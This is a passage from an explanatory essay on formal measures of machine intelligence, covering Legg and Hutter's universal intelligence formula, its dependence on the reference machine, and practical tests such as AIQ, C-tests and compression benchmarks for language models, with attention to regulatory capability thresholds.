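The weights would have to rise with difficulty, because weights that fell would favour trivial controllers even more. Even Legg and Hutter's complex environment that gives reward whatever the agent does would then get the highest weight, because doing nothing is an adequate policy there.

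Suppose, then, that each environment's weight is proportional to its difficulty, measured by the length of the shortest adequate policy. In this invented example, that length is 1 bit each for "free reward", "up pays" and "down pays", 3 bits for "alternating pays", 4 for the room and 90 for chess. The lengths total 100 bits, so each bit adds 0.01 to an environment's weight. The last column of the table shows the result.

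| Agent | Original formula | Minus random agent's score | Symmetric rewards | Weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "up" | 0.383 | −0.016 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Thermostat | 0.391 | −0.008 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Random agent | 0.398 | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Table learner | 0.518 | +0.120 | +0.120 | 0.082 |
| Two-step memory | 0.532 | +0.134 | +0.134 | 0.096 |
| Chess master | 0.383 | −0.016 | 0 | 0.940 |

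In this class, weighting tasks by difficulty resolves both complaints by lowering the floor to a few hundredths of a point and ranking the thermostat above the coin-tosser. But the chess master gets 0.940 for being good at one thing, the result Legg and Hutter designed their formula to avoid. A class with many unrelated hard tasks would be fairer to generalists, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

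The length of a policy is also a poor guide to how hard the policy is to find. Against a chess program that always replies the same way, a list of 40 winning moves is an adequate policy. With about 35 legal moves per turn, the list is only about 205 bits long, however long the search for it took.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deal with hard tasks by giving complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do and by selecting environments to suit the level of the system being tested. They present this as a way to avoid choosing between simple and complex environments when testing time is limited. A thermostat would never get far enough for the hard environments to matter, and a capable system would not spend most of the test on environments that a thermostat can handle. This looks like the most promising of the repairs considered here because, together with balanced rewards, it addresses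 both complaints without letting one task decide the score.

### The thermostat under other measures

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system steers towards a goal, regardless of how many kinds of goal it can handle. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation power in bits. His method ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and counts how many halvings of the full set it takes to reach that fraction.

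A thermostat that sets the heater once an hour has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible schedules for a day. If exactly one schedule is right at every hour, a thermostat that follows it scores 24 bits. A heater left on all day when only twelve hours are cold is right for half the hours, about the same as a typical random schedule. About 58% of schedules do at least as well, so it scores 0.8 bits.

Optimisation power therefore separates a thermostat from a constant action very clearly, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula. However, its bits add up over time regardless of how difficult the task is. After nine days the thermostat has 216 bits, more than the 205 bits that a 40-move chess win would score even if only one sequence of moves could win. Setting the heater every minute instead of every hour would multiply the thermostat's total by 60. Yudkowsky did not equate optimisation power with intelligence,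 which he thought required efficiency and success across many domains.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They compare two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence, and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The other assumes that it acts completely at random. The measure is the improvement in predictive accuracy:

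goal-directedness = E[log p(action) − log(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability the goal-based prediction assigns to the action taken, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. The level of competence is chosen to make the prediction as accurate as possible. Contributions from separate decisions add up.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a two-way choice. A thermostat also faces a two-way choice at each reading, so it too scores 0.69. Over 24 readings it scores 16.6, which is 24 bits in Yudkowsky's units. A heater that is always on scores 0 for the temperature goal.

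A system always scores zero on this measure for a goal it cannot affect. Easy goals also give lower scores, because success is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing a goal when many policies would achieve it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a small grid world from one square to three, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although a fourth square raised it slightly to 18.9.

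But a system can get the maximum score without being good at achieving the goal. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats only warm rooms, also gets the maximum, because assuming that it works against the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. The heater that is always on gets the maximum too if the supposed goal is to keep the heater on. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every policy without randomness is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so the evaluator has to define the goal in terms of other variables, such as the temperature. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The heater example gives some support to that conclusion, although a measure can still be useful once people agree on the variables.

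In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) accept that the answer depends on the observer. They ask whether a system is easier to explain as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. This sense of "agent" is narrower than Legg and Hutter's. They begin with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update them according to how well each kind of explanation predicts the system's behaviour.

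They tested this on a triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the distant blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although its behaviour could also be described as wanting to avoid walls.

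Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat as a borderline case, though they did not run the test on one. "Heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions, so neither has a clear advantage. They also note that following a fixed rule doesn't by itself make a system a device. AlphaGo's move-choosing network can play Go well by reacting to the board, without any search. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

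### Is a positive score a mistake?

Someone who thinks a system either has intelligence or lacks it will regard any positive score for a thermostat as an error. MacDermott and colleagues discuss an earlier all-or-nothing definition of agency, under which an agent is a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. On a plain reading, a thermostat fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold. It would presumably get no credit under Chollet's measure either, since its makers supplied all its skill and it acquires none.

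But Legg and Hutter's definition is about achieving goals, and a thermostat does achieve one. If intelligence comes in degrees, a device that reliably controls one variable should rank slightly above one that controls nothing. MacDermott and colleagues defend a continuous measure on similar grounds, as closer to Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. On this view, the thermostat deserves the 0.008 it earns in the room by beating chance. The other 0.383 is hard to defend, because a heater stuck in the "on" position would also earn it.

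The high floor is a minor problem for a capability threshold. No one needs a threshold to distinguish a thermostat from an advanced AI system, and subtracting a constant from every score moves the cut-off by the same amount. The low weight of hard tasks is a much bigger problem. Suppose two systems play the five simple games perfectly, but only one has mastered chess. The system without chess scores 0.546875 and the other scores 0.546876, so a cut-off meant to separate them would have to fall between those two numbers.

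## Does the ranking survive a change of reference machine?

Every weight in Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the length of a program, and therefore on the reference machine that runs it. The usual reason not to worry about this is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and U′, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_U′(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on machine U, and c is the length of the interpreter. A second interpreter gives a bound in the other direction. The constant matters less for complex objects. If both interpreters take 100 bits, the complexities measured on the two machines can differ by up to 100 bits, which is twice the length of a 50-bit program but only 0.01% of the length of a million-bit one.

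Prediction is fairly well protected against a change of reference machine. Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining all programs that fit the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the method makes only a limited number of errors if a deterministic computable rule generates the sequence. Changing the machine raises that limit by a constant.

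The protection works only in the long run. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that, for any short sequence and any finite continuation of it, there is a machine on which Solomonoff prediction will predict that continuation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) adds that exact Solomonoff predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate, but no computer can calculate them, and computable approximations do not always converge.

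An agent's score is even less protected from a change of reference machine, because no evidence corrects the formula's weights. A constant number of extra bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000 for 10 bits, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2006 that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and that this could be significant for agents simpler than the machine.

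### A machine that favours "up"

In the invented class of five games, a small change of reference machine is enough to change the ranking. Suppose a second machine has a one-bit program for "up pays". On this machine, "free reward" takes 4 bits, "down pays" 6, "alternating pays" 7, and chess still 20. No program is more than 3 bits longer or 2 bits shorter than on the first machine, so the two machines agree about as closely as one could hope from the invariance theorem.

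| Agent | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step memory | 0.517 | 0.560 |
| Table learner | 0.503 | 0.556 |
| Random agent | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Chess master | 0.375001 | 0.562501 |
| Constant "up" | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

The constant policy moves from last place to second, ahead of both learners. "Up pays" now has a weight of one half, and the learners lose 5% of that, or 0.025, because they still make occasional random moves. The table learner earns only 0.019 from "down pays" and "alternating pays" together, and the learner with two-step memory earns only 0.022.

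Hibbard showed that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. For any environment, he constructed a machine on which every agent's score is half its value in that environment, plus an amount that can be made as small as one likes by increasing a number n. The program "1" runs the chosen environment. Programs that begin with 1 to n zeros followed by a 1 never finish. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of it in the ordinary way.

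With n = 20, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than one millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores about one half, and a brilliant general learner that always loses at chess scores almost nothing. The machine is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program by adding 21 bits to it.

An ideal learner would still do well on the second machine in the table. The agent built on AIXI's principle for the five games would score the maximum of 0.586, because losing a round barely lowers its score. AIXI itself would do badly only on a machine that favours environments in which a mistake is permanent.

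### Heaven, hell and dogma

Leike and Hutter described such machines. They work with a slightly larger class of environments than the original measure and discount later rewards explicitly. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the discount factors have a finite sum.

A universal prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. Scaling all the weights down and giving the freed weight to a single environment produces another universal prior, because every weight is still positive.

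In one example, 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. An agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and an agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, regardless of what either would do in all other environments. Making the programs for those other environments only about 10 bits longer is enough to reduce their weights to a thousandth.

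The indifference prior gives every agent the same expected reward. It requires that rewards stop counting after a fixed number of rounds, m. If there are two actions, the reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as instructions for whether to swap them in each round. With three rounds, every game then comes in eight equally weighted versions, one for each pattern of swaps. Averaged over these versions, any sequence of choices is equivalent to coin flips, so an agent that always plays "up" does as well as one that thinks hard about every move.

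This machine has to be built for a particular lifetime, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer. The machine's shortest program must also be longer than m bits, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural.

The dogmatic prior doesn't require a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter construct it from any universal prior and any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing". They add an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell the first time it deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

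While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the new prior predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay at 1 to ε. If the agent deviates, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), the probability that the threat is empty multiplied by the highest possible reward. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore follow the policy, and never learn whether the threat was real, as long as the expected reward for following it under the original prior is more than 0.01.

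Leike and Hutter apply this to a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit. Under a dogmatic prior for a policy that predicts every third bit correctly, AIXI also predicts only a third correctly, which is worse than random guessing. AIXI avoids this if it maximizes only the next reward, because the prospect of a lifetime in hell then does not affect its choices.

These constructions lead to their main results about the measure:

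- For any computable policy, there is a universal prior on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing. It cannot reach the maximum exactly, because no computable policy can, and the maximum on that prior need not be close to 1.
- For any fixed version of the measure, there is an AIXI, built for a different prior, that scores as close as one likes to the minimum.
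- For any AIXI whose first action doesn't depend on chance, there is a version of the measure that gives it at most ε, although other agents score at least 1 − ε. The rigged environment simply sends AIXI's first action to hell and every other first action to heaven.

AIXI still has the highest score when scored on its own reference machine. But Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective", and Leike writes in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

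The thesis allows for exceptions in some classes of environment where an agent can always return to any situation it has left. If an ideal agent's prior covers only a suitable class of this kind, and the agent looks further and further ahead, it will eventually act optimally whatever its early beliefs. A measure could be restricted to such environments, but it would then omit every task in which a mistake is permanent. The restriction also would not settle the ranking of imperfect agents, because all five invented games let an agent recover from mistakes, and shifting the weights of two of them still changed the ranking.

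### The search for a natural machine

These theorems all show that bad machines exist, but not that two sensible choices of machine would ever rank two AI systems differently by intelligence. Someone who wants to keep the measure can therefore try to exclude the bad machines.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest internal states. A limit on size would exclude a machine rigged in favour of a strong chess program, because that machine would have to contain a description of chess or of the program. Legg and Veness provide some evidence for this approach. They tried one simple machine in their practical test and got similar results after making minor changes to it.

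A limit on machine size is less effective against dogmas about simple policies. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the interpreters between an ordinary machine and their dogmatic one must be. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. An interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. If the policy is "do nothing", that description may be short. Small machines may therefore still favour agents that do very little, which a measure of intelligence should rank lowest.

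One could instead require short interpreters to and from a machine that everyone trusts, but Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of that machine.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to define naturalness without starting from a trusted machine. He takes a string of a million coin tosses and a "bad" computer that prints it when given the single bit 0. If the input begins with 1, the bad computer runs the rest on a "nice" computer. The probability that random input produces the string is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on the nice computer and more than ½ on the bad one. However, the bad computer can imitate the nice one with one extra bit, while the nice computer needs the million tosses as data to imitate the bad one.

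Müller proposed that unnatural computers are hard for other computers to simulate. He imagined a random walk among all universal computers, where each step goes to a computer that the current one can simulate, and more often to one that is easy to simulate. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the computer was.

Müller proved that the walk between computers does not settle into stable shares when all computers are included. There is an endless chain of computers in which the walk is very likely to move from each one to a slightly modified copy of it. A walk that starts at the beginning of this chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever. Some restricted sets of computers do give stable shares, but none is uniquely natural, because consistently renaming the outputs of all the computers in one set produces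 another that works equally well. Müller concludes that no similar approach can completely remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. That volume is a fact about the world rather than a convention. But it is not obviously a good guide to which tasks should count in a measure of intelligence, and the smallest machine for a complicated environment would be hard to find.

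According to the same paper, Solomonoff found an objective universal device but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the theory. This is reasonable for a predictor, since someone who knows a lot about a subject should start with different expectations from someone who knows nothing, and further data can correct both. But when a test decides which companies have legal duties, the prior information comes from whoever designs the test, and the companies may not share it.

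### Convention, agreement and votes

If no reference machine is natural, an official body could choose one, as governments once agreed on the length of the metre. But changing the reference machine can reverse the order of two agents, while changing the unit of length never affects which of two tables is longer. Agreeing on a machine would therefore make scores comparable without giving anyone a reason to believe the ranking.

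*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* offers a partial remedy for prediction, which is to put a large body of prior knowledge, at the extreme all of science, before the data. With that much data, the method's predictions depend very little on the machine. A measure of intelligence could similarly count an environment as simple if it has a short description given that knowledge. This would probably make the ranking less sensitive to the details of the machine, but the ranking would then depend heavily on which knowledge was included, much as it had depended on the choice of machine.

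A more cautious approach is to choose a set of machines and rank one agent above another only when their order is the same on every machine in the set. In the invented class, the learner with two-step memory, the table learner and the random agent keep their order on every machine, because each dominates the next. The learners also score higher than the constant policy on every machine that changes each program's length by at most 2 bits. The second machine reversed that order because it made "down pays" 3 bits longer.

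In the class of all computable environments, a ranking of agents can hold across reference machines only if the set of machines is restricted. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another in this class. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a situation in which they first choose different actions. One environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives the first the highest possible reward forever and the second the lowest. Another environment does the reverse. A prior that gives almost all the weight to one of these environments ranks the agent it favors higher, so if every universal machine is allowed, neither agent ranks above the other on all of them.

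Alexander drops numerical scores. He treats environments as voters in an election among three candidates: "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equally intelligent". Each environment votes according to which agent earned more reward there, regardless of the margin. This removes the weights, but the method still needs a rule for turning infinitely many votes into a result.

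Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any rule that respects unanimous preferences and orders any two candidates using only how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one voter decides every election. In the five-game class, one game would have to decide the whole ranking, and if that game were "up pays", the constant policy would rank above both learners.

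With infinitely many environments as voters, other rules exist. Each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of voters win an election. Exactly one of any set and its complement wins. The overlap of two winning sets also wins, as does any larger set that contains a winning one. These properties ensure that any two agents are comparable and that the comparisons never form a cycle. If the ultrafilter is "free", no single environment is a dictator.

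Alexander proved some general results about these comparisons. For instance, suppose A beats A′ and B beats B′. Then a team that acts as A when its first observation is an even number and as B when it is odd beats the corresponding team of A′ and B′. He leaves open whether this holds for Legg and Hutter's measure.

Nobody can use a free ultrafilter to rank real systems, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that it is impossible to exhibit one. Alexander describes his comparisons as purely theoretical and not useful for concrete computations. They also depend on which ultrafilter is chosen, since different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. He regards this as an advantage because different ultrafilters might measure different types of intelligence. That seems right as a description of intelligence, but a regulator would have to choose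 an ultrafilter instead of a reference machine.

### What a regulator would have to defend

Suppose a law imposed duties on any system that scored at least 0.5 in the invented class. On the first machine, the law would cover the two learners but not the constant policy. On the second, it would also cover the constant policy, so a system that always takes the same action would count as advanced. Both machines are universal, and no theorem determines which one the law should use. Someone who prefers the first has to make an argument about which tasks matter, namely that a game which rewards only "up" doesn't deserve half the weight.

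Hibbard made this kind of choice openly. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum program length so that a few very short programs could not dominate the score, and a maximum so that the number of programs would be finite. He also included numerical operations to make the environments more like the physical world. Critics can dispute each of these decisions without first working out which environments an abstract machine weights most heavily.

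A regulator that used a measure that depends on a reference machine could publish the machine, explain which tasks it favours and why, and recalculate the scores on machines that critics propose. If a system is above the cut-off on all of them, the choice of machine is not a good reason to contest the duties that apply to it. If it is above the cut-off on only some, the regulator has to decide whether it needs safeguards based on what it can do in particular tasks, rather than on the score.

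## Can these measures be computed, and what happened when researchers tried?

No computer can calculate a universal intelligence score, even on a reference machine that everyone accepts. One obstacle is that the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, one could run programs in order of length until one of them prints it. But if a 40-bit program prints the string, some shorter programs will still be running, and any of them might yet print it too. No general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop (the halting problem). Silva (2026) notes in *The program is still there* that no general procedure can therefore certify that a program is the shortest.

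The formula's two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the rounds in each environment, are also a problem, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out. Legg and Veness add that in practice nobody can know whether a program will keep its total reward below 1, as the definition requires. Anyone who wants to compute a score has to choose a machine, a finite sample of programs, a limit on computing time and a number of rounds.

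One way to get a computable complexity is to charge programs for time as well as length. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time), over all programs that produce x

If a 10-bit program prints a string in 1,024 steps, the string's Levin complexity is at most 20. A 5-bit program could give a lower value only by finishing in fewer than 2¹⁵ steps, so the search can stop running it at that point. Every other program that could give a lower value has a similar time limit, so the search must end.

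Another way is to use a language small enough to list all its programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) does this with 177,591 programs that generate sequences built from three symbols. The program that prints 1 forever takes 3.58 bits, and the most complex ones take 20.43. The most complex kind makes up 99.7% of the programs but has about 15% of the weight. The weights are exact, but only for this class, whose most complex programs are rules for getting the next symbol from the last two.

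### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random. Coin tosses produce short programs more often, in the proportions that the weights require, so they ran the agent in the environment each program defined and took a plain average of the rewards. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Every program that produces a given environment counts towards its weight, not only the shortest. The drawback is that the evaluator learns the length of one program for each sampled environment, but not how complex the environment is.

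Legg and Veness used a version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, as their reference machine. The instructions move along a tape in either direction, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read, write, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each round, the program runs with the agent's latest and earlier actions on its input tape. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. For example, a program of three instructions can read the agent's action and write it twice, in which case the agent earns the most reward by always choosing the action with the highest number.

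They discarded any program that used more than 1,000 steps in a round, though about 90% of programs finished in time. They deleted pairs of instructions that cancel out, and rejected programs that lacked a read instruction or a write instruction. Rejecting those without a read instruction removed the simplest environments that reward an agent regardless of what it does. Each trial lasted a fixed number of rounds, up to 100,000, and every reward counted equally. Discounting would have given the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has learned most.

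Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- *Random* chooses every action by chance.
- *Freq* records the average reward for each action, ignores observations, and usually takes the action with the best record.
- *Q(0)* is the basic form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation.
- *Q(λ)* also gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward.
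- *HLQ(λ)* is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- *MC-AIXI* approximates AIXI by learning a predictive model and simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples in each test, except for tests of MC-AIXI, which needed far more computing. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in the order of the list, starting from zero for Random, as they had expected. They searched for the best settings for each agent, then published the scores in a graph with error bars for approximately 95% confidence.

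In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost first place because its model takes longer to learn. The order of the other agents stayed the same. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short trials, but failed. The number of rounds can therefore determine which agent ranks first.

They also varied MC-AIXI's power. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it learn from a longer stretch of recent history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure. The results stayed similar after minor changes to the machine, including more or fewer symbols on the tape, a different order of reward and observation, and more computing time.

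This is the best evidence that a version of universal intelligence can rank real programs sensibly, and it supports the order of simple learners that Legg and Hutter had argued for without proof. But the evidence is limited because most of the agents are refinements of one another, so many tests of learning would probably have put them in the same order. Legg and Veness also say that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct.

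Random sampling also worsens the neglect of hard tasks. In the invented class, chess has a weight of about one in a million, so a plain sample of 10,000 programs would include it in only about one test in a hundred. In the other 99, a chess master would get no credit for chess. Legg and Veness made their estimates more precise by sampling more from the groups of programs on which results varied most, then correcting for this in the average. For HLQ(λ), this reduced the share of sampled programs with 10 symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. Such a method spends more of the testing time on long programs, but the correction leaves their weight in the score unchanged.

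AIQ keeps the main parts of the original definition: rewards, an agent that acts, a universal machine, and a preference for short programs. It drops the infinite future, the rule that total reward cannot exceed 1, and every environment that needs too much computation.

### C-tests and the anytime test

A decade before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had built a test that resembles part of an ordinary IQ test. Their C-test (the C stands for comprehension) asks for the next letter in a series, and Levin complexity measures the difficulty of each series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give these examples:

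| Levin complexity | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

The second series interleaves two simpler ones, one that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e, g).

A series can always continue in more than one way, so the designers required each answer to be "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length gives a different one. Hernández-Orallo shows that this rules out a, b, b, c, c. The rule "write the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "write a once and every later letter twice" gives d, and the two rules are about equally simple.

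People's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. This supports the claim that the test measures something relevant in humans, but it did not make the test suitable for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could score reasonably well on typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore accept that C-tests capture perhaps only part of intelligence. Legg and Veness object that a test without interaction leaves out exploration, because the agent never has to choose between trying something new and using what it knows. C-tests also require more computation as they get harder. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

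In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that restored interaction and could stop at any time, with a more reliable score the longer it ran. It has to suit an agent of unknown ability and unknown speed, so it begins with the simplest environments and allows only a microsecond for each. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose an unused environment close to the current level of complexity. It must be balanced, so that random actions earn zero on average, and the agent must always have some way to affect its later rewards.
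2. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, between −1 and 1.
3. Raise the level if the reward was positive and lower it if negative, multiplying it by 1 plus half the reward. At level 8, a reward of 0.5 leads to level 10 and a reward of −0.5 to level 6.
4. Increase the time allowed for the next environment by half.

After 35 environments, which together take about three seconds, the time limit for each environment rises above one second, so the test soon becomes slow enough for a person to act. The final score is the average reward over all environments. Strong agents face harder environments than weak ones, but each positive reward raises the level, so agents that reach higher levels generally have a larger total reward.

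When a test counts time, an agent could cheat by acting at random very quickly until it has a lucky run, then doing nothing for the rest of the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count a smaller share of an agent's actions the earlier it stops. If it takes ten actions in the first tenth of the time and then stops, only the first action counts.

The test also shares a problem with the measure it is based on: an environment's complexity may not match its difficulty. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, an environment becomes complicated only after one exact sequence of actions. With two possible actions and a ten-step sequence, an agent acting at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the complicated part on each attempt. If it doesn't, the environment will seem simple to it, even though the program that defines the environment is long.

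The anytime test keeps interaction, rewards and program length from Legg and Hutter's definition. It replaces their fixed weights with an adaptive sample and counts speed, which they deliberately left out.

### Humans against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people and a Q-learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

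Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two objects, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved around the cells in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards behind it and Evil left negative ones. The player could see every cell but did not know which object was which, and had to learn to follow Good and avoid Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that gave no hint of which object was Good. The program received the same information as data.

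| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 |

Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would have averaged zero. The difference between humans and the program was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and the number of cells had no significant effect on performance. Both did worse when the patterns of Good and Evil were more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for humans and −0.44 for the program.

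With only 20 people, a non-significant result could hide a real difference. But the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.09 in the program's favour to about 0.05 in the humans' favour, so a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and some of their choices had favoured the program. They had tried 400 combinations of settings for it on similar environments, and it started each environment afresh, which people could not do. The environments were also much simpler than the theory allowed, because Good and Evil repeated fixed patterns and never reacted to the player.

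Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the deeper problem might be the weighting itself. It favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction almost impossible, so people can make little use of their knowledge or social abilities. The group wanted more weight on environments that involve social abilities and accumulated knowledge. Legg and Veness instead blamed the particular environments used, which did not come from a universal machine and whose simple random patterns probably suited algorithms better than people.

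A defender of Legg and Hutter's definition could accept the result, since they had suspected that humans might not score very high. On that view, the experiment shows that people are poor at finding patterns without familiar clues. This position is consistent, but it gives up on the score matching what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. If a university lecturer and a basic learning program get the same score, the score does little to help decide which of them needs safeguards.

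### Asking language models for short programs

Another kind of test relies on language models' ability to write programs. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that prints it. Anyone can run the program to check that it works and then count its bits, although there is no way to check that it is the shortest.

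One example is a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits) that contains some arbitrary numbers, a run counting up in threes, a run counting up in ones, and a repeated passage. The standard compression program gzip cannot shorten it, but a program that describes each part is 320 bits long.

Yoran and colleagues tested models on fragments of text, recorded speech and human DNA, and on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote correct programs for 45% of the artificial sequences, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so for 33%. GPT-4o did better on some of the natural data, reaching 54% on text and 70% on one audio format. But in a sample of the two models' correct programs for natural data, over 95% simply repeated the input. In every category, GPT-4o's correct programs were on average longer than the gzip versions of the same sequences.

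A much smaller model, trained on a million pairs of artificial sequences and their programs, got 92.5% of the artificial sequences right with programs little more than half the length of the gzip versions. It got almost none of the natural sequences right, so a high score on one distribution of programs did not show a general ability to compress. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

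The KoLMogorov Test has almost nothing in common with Legg and Hutter's definition except the idea of the shortest program. It has no actions, rewards or goals. It uses Python as the reference machine and measures program length with gzip, and some of the models' poor results may be due to gzip's inefficiency on short Python code.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the task is to find a formula that reproduces a short sequence. Its main ranking uses 100 binary sequences. Correct answers fall into three classes: those that only print the sequence earn 0.01 points, those that list the positions of the 1s earn 0.1, and all other correct formulas earn 1. The test then multiplies each class's points by a factor below 1 that reflects how well the answers compress the sequences, and averages the results.

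| Model | Correct answers | Type of correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 100% | positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 81% | positions | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 20% | positions (14%), other formulas (6%) | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 100% | printing | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | – | 0.000 |

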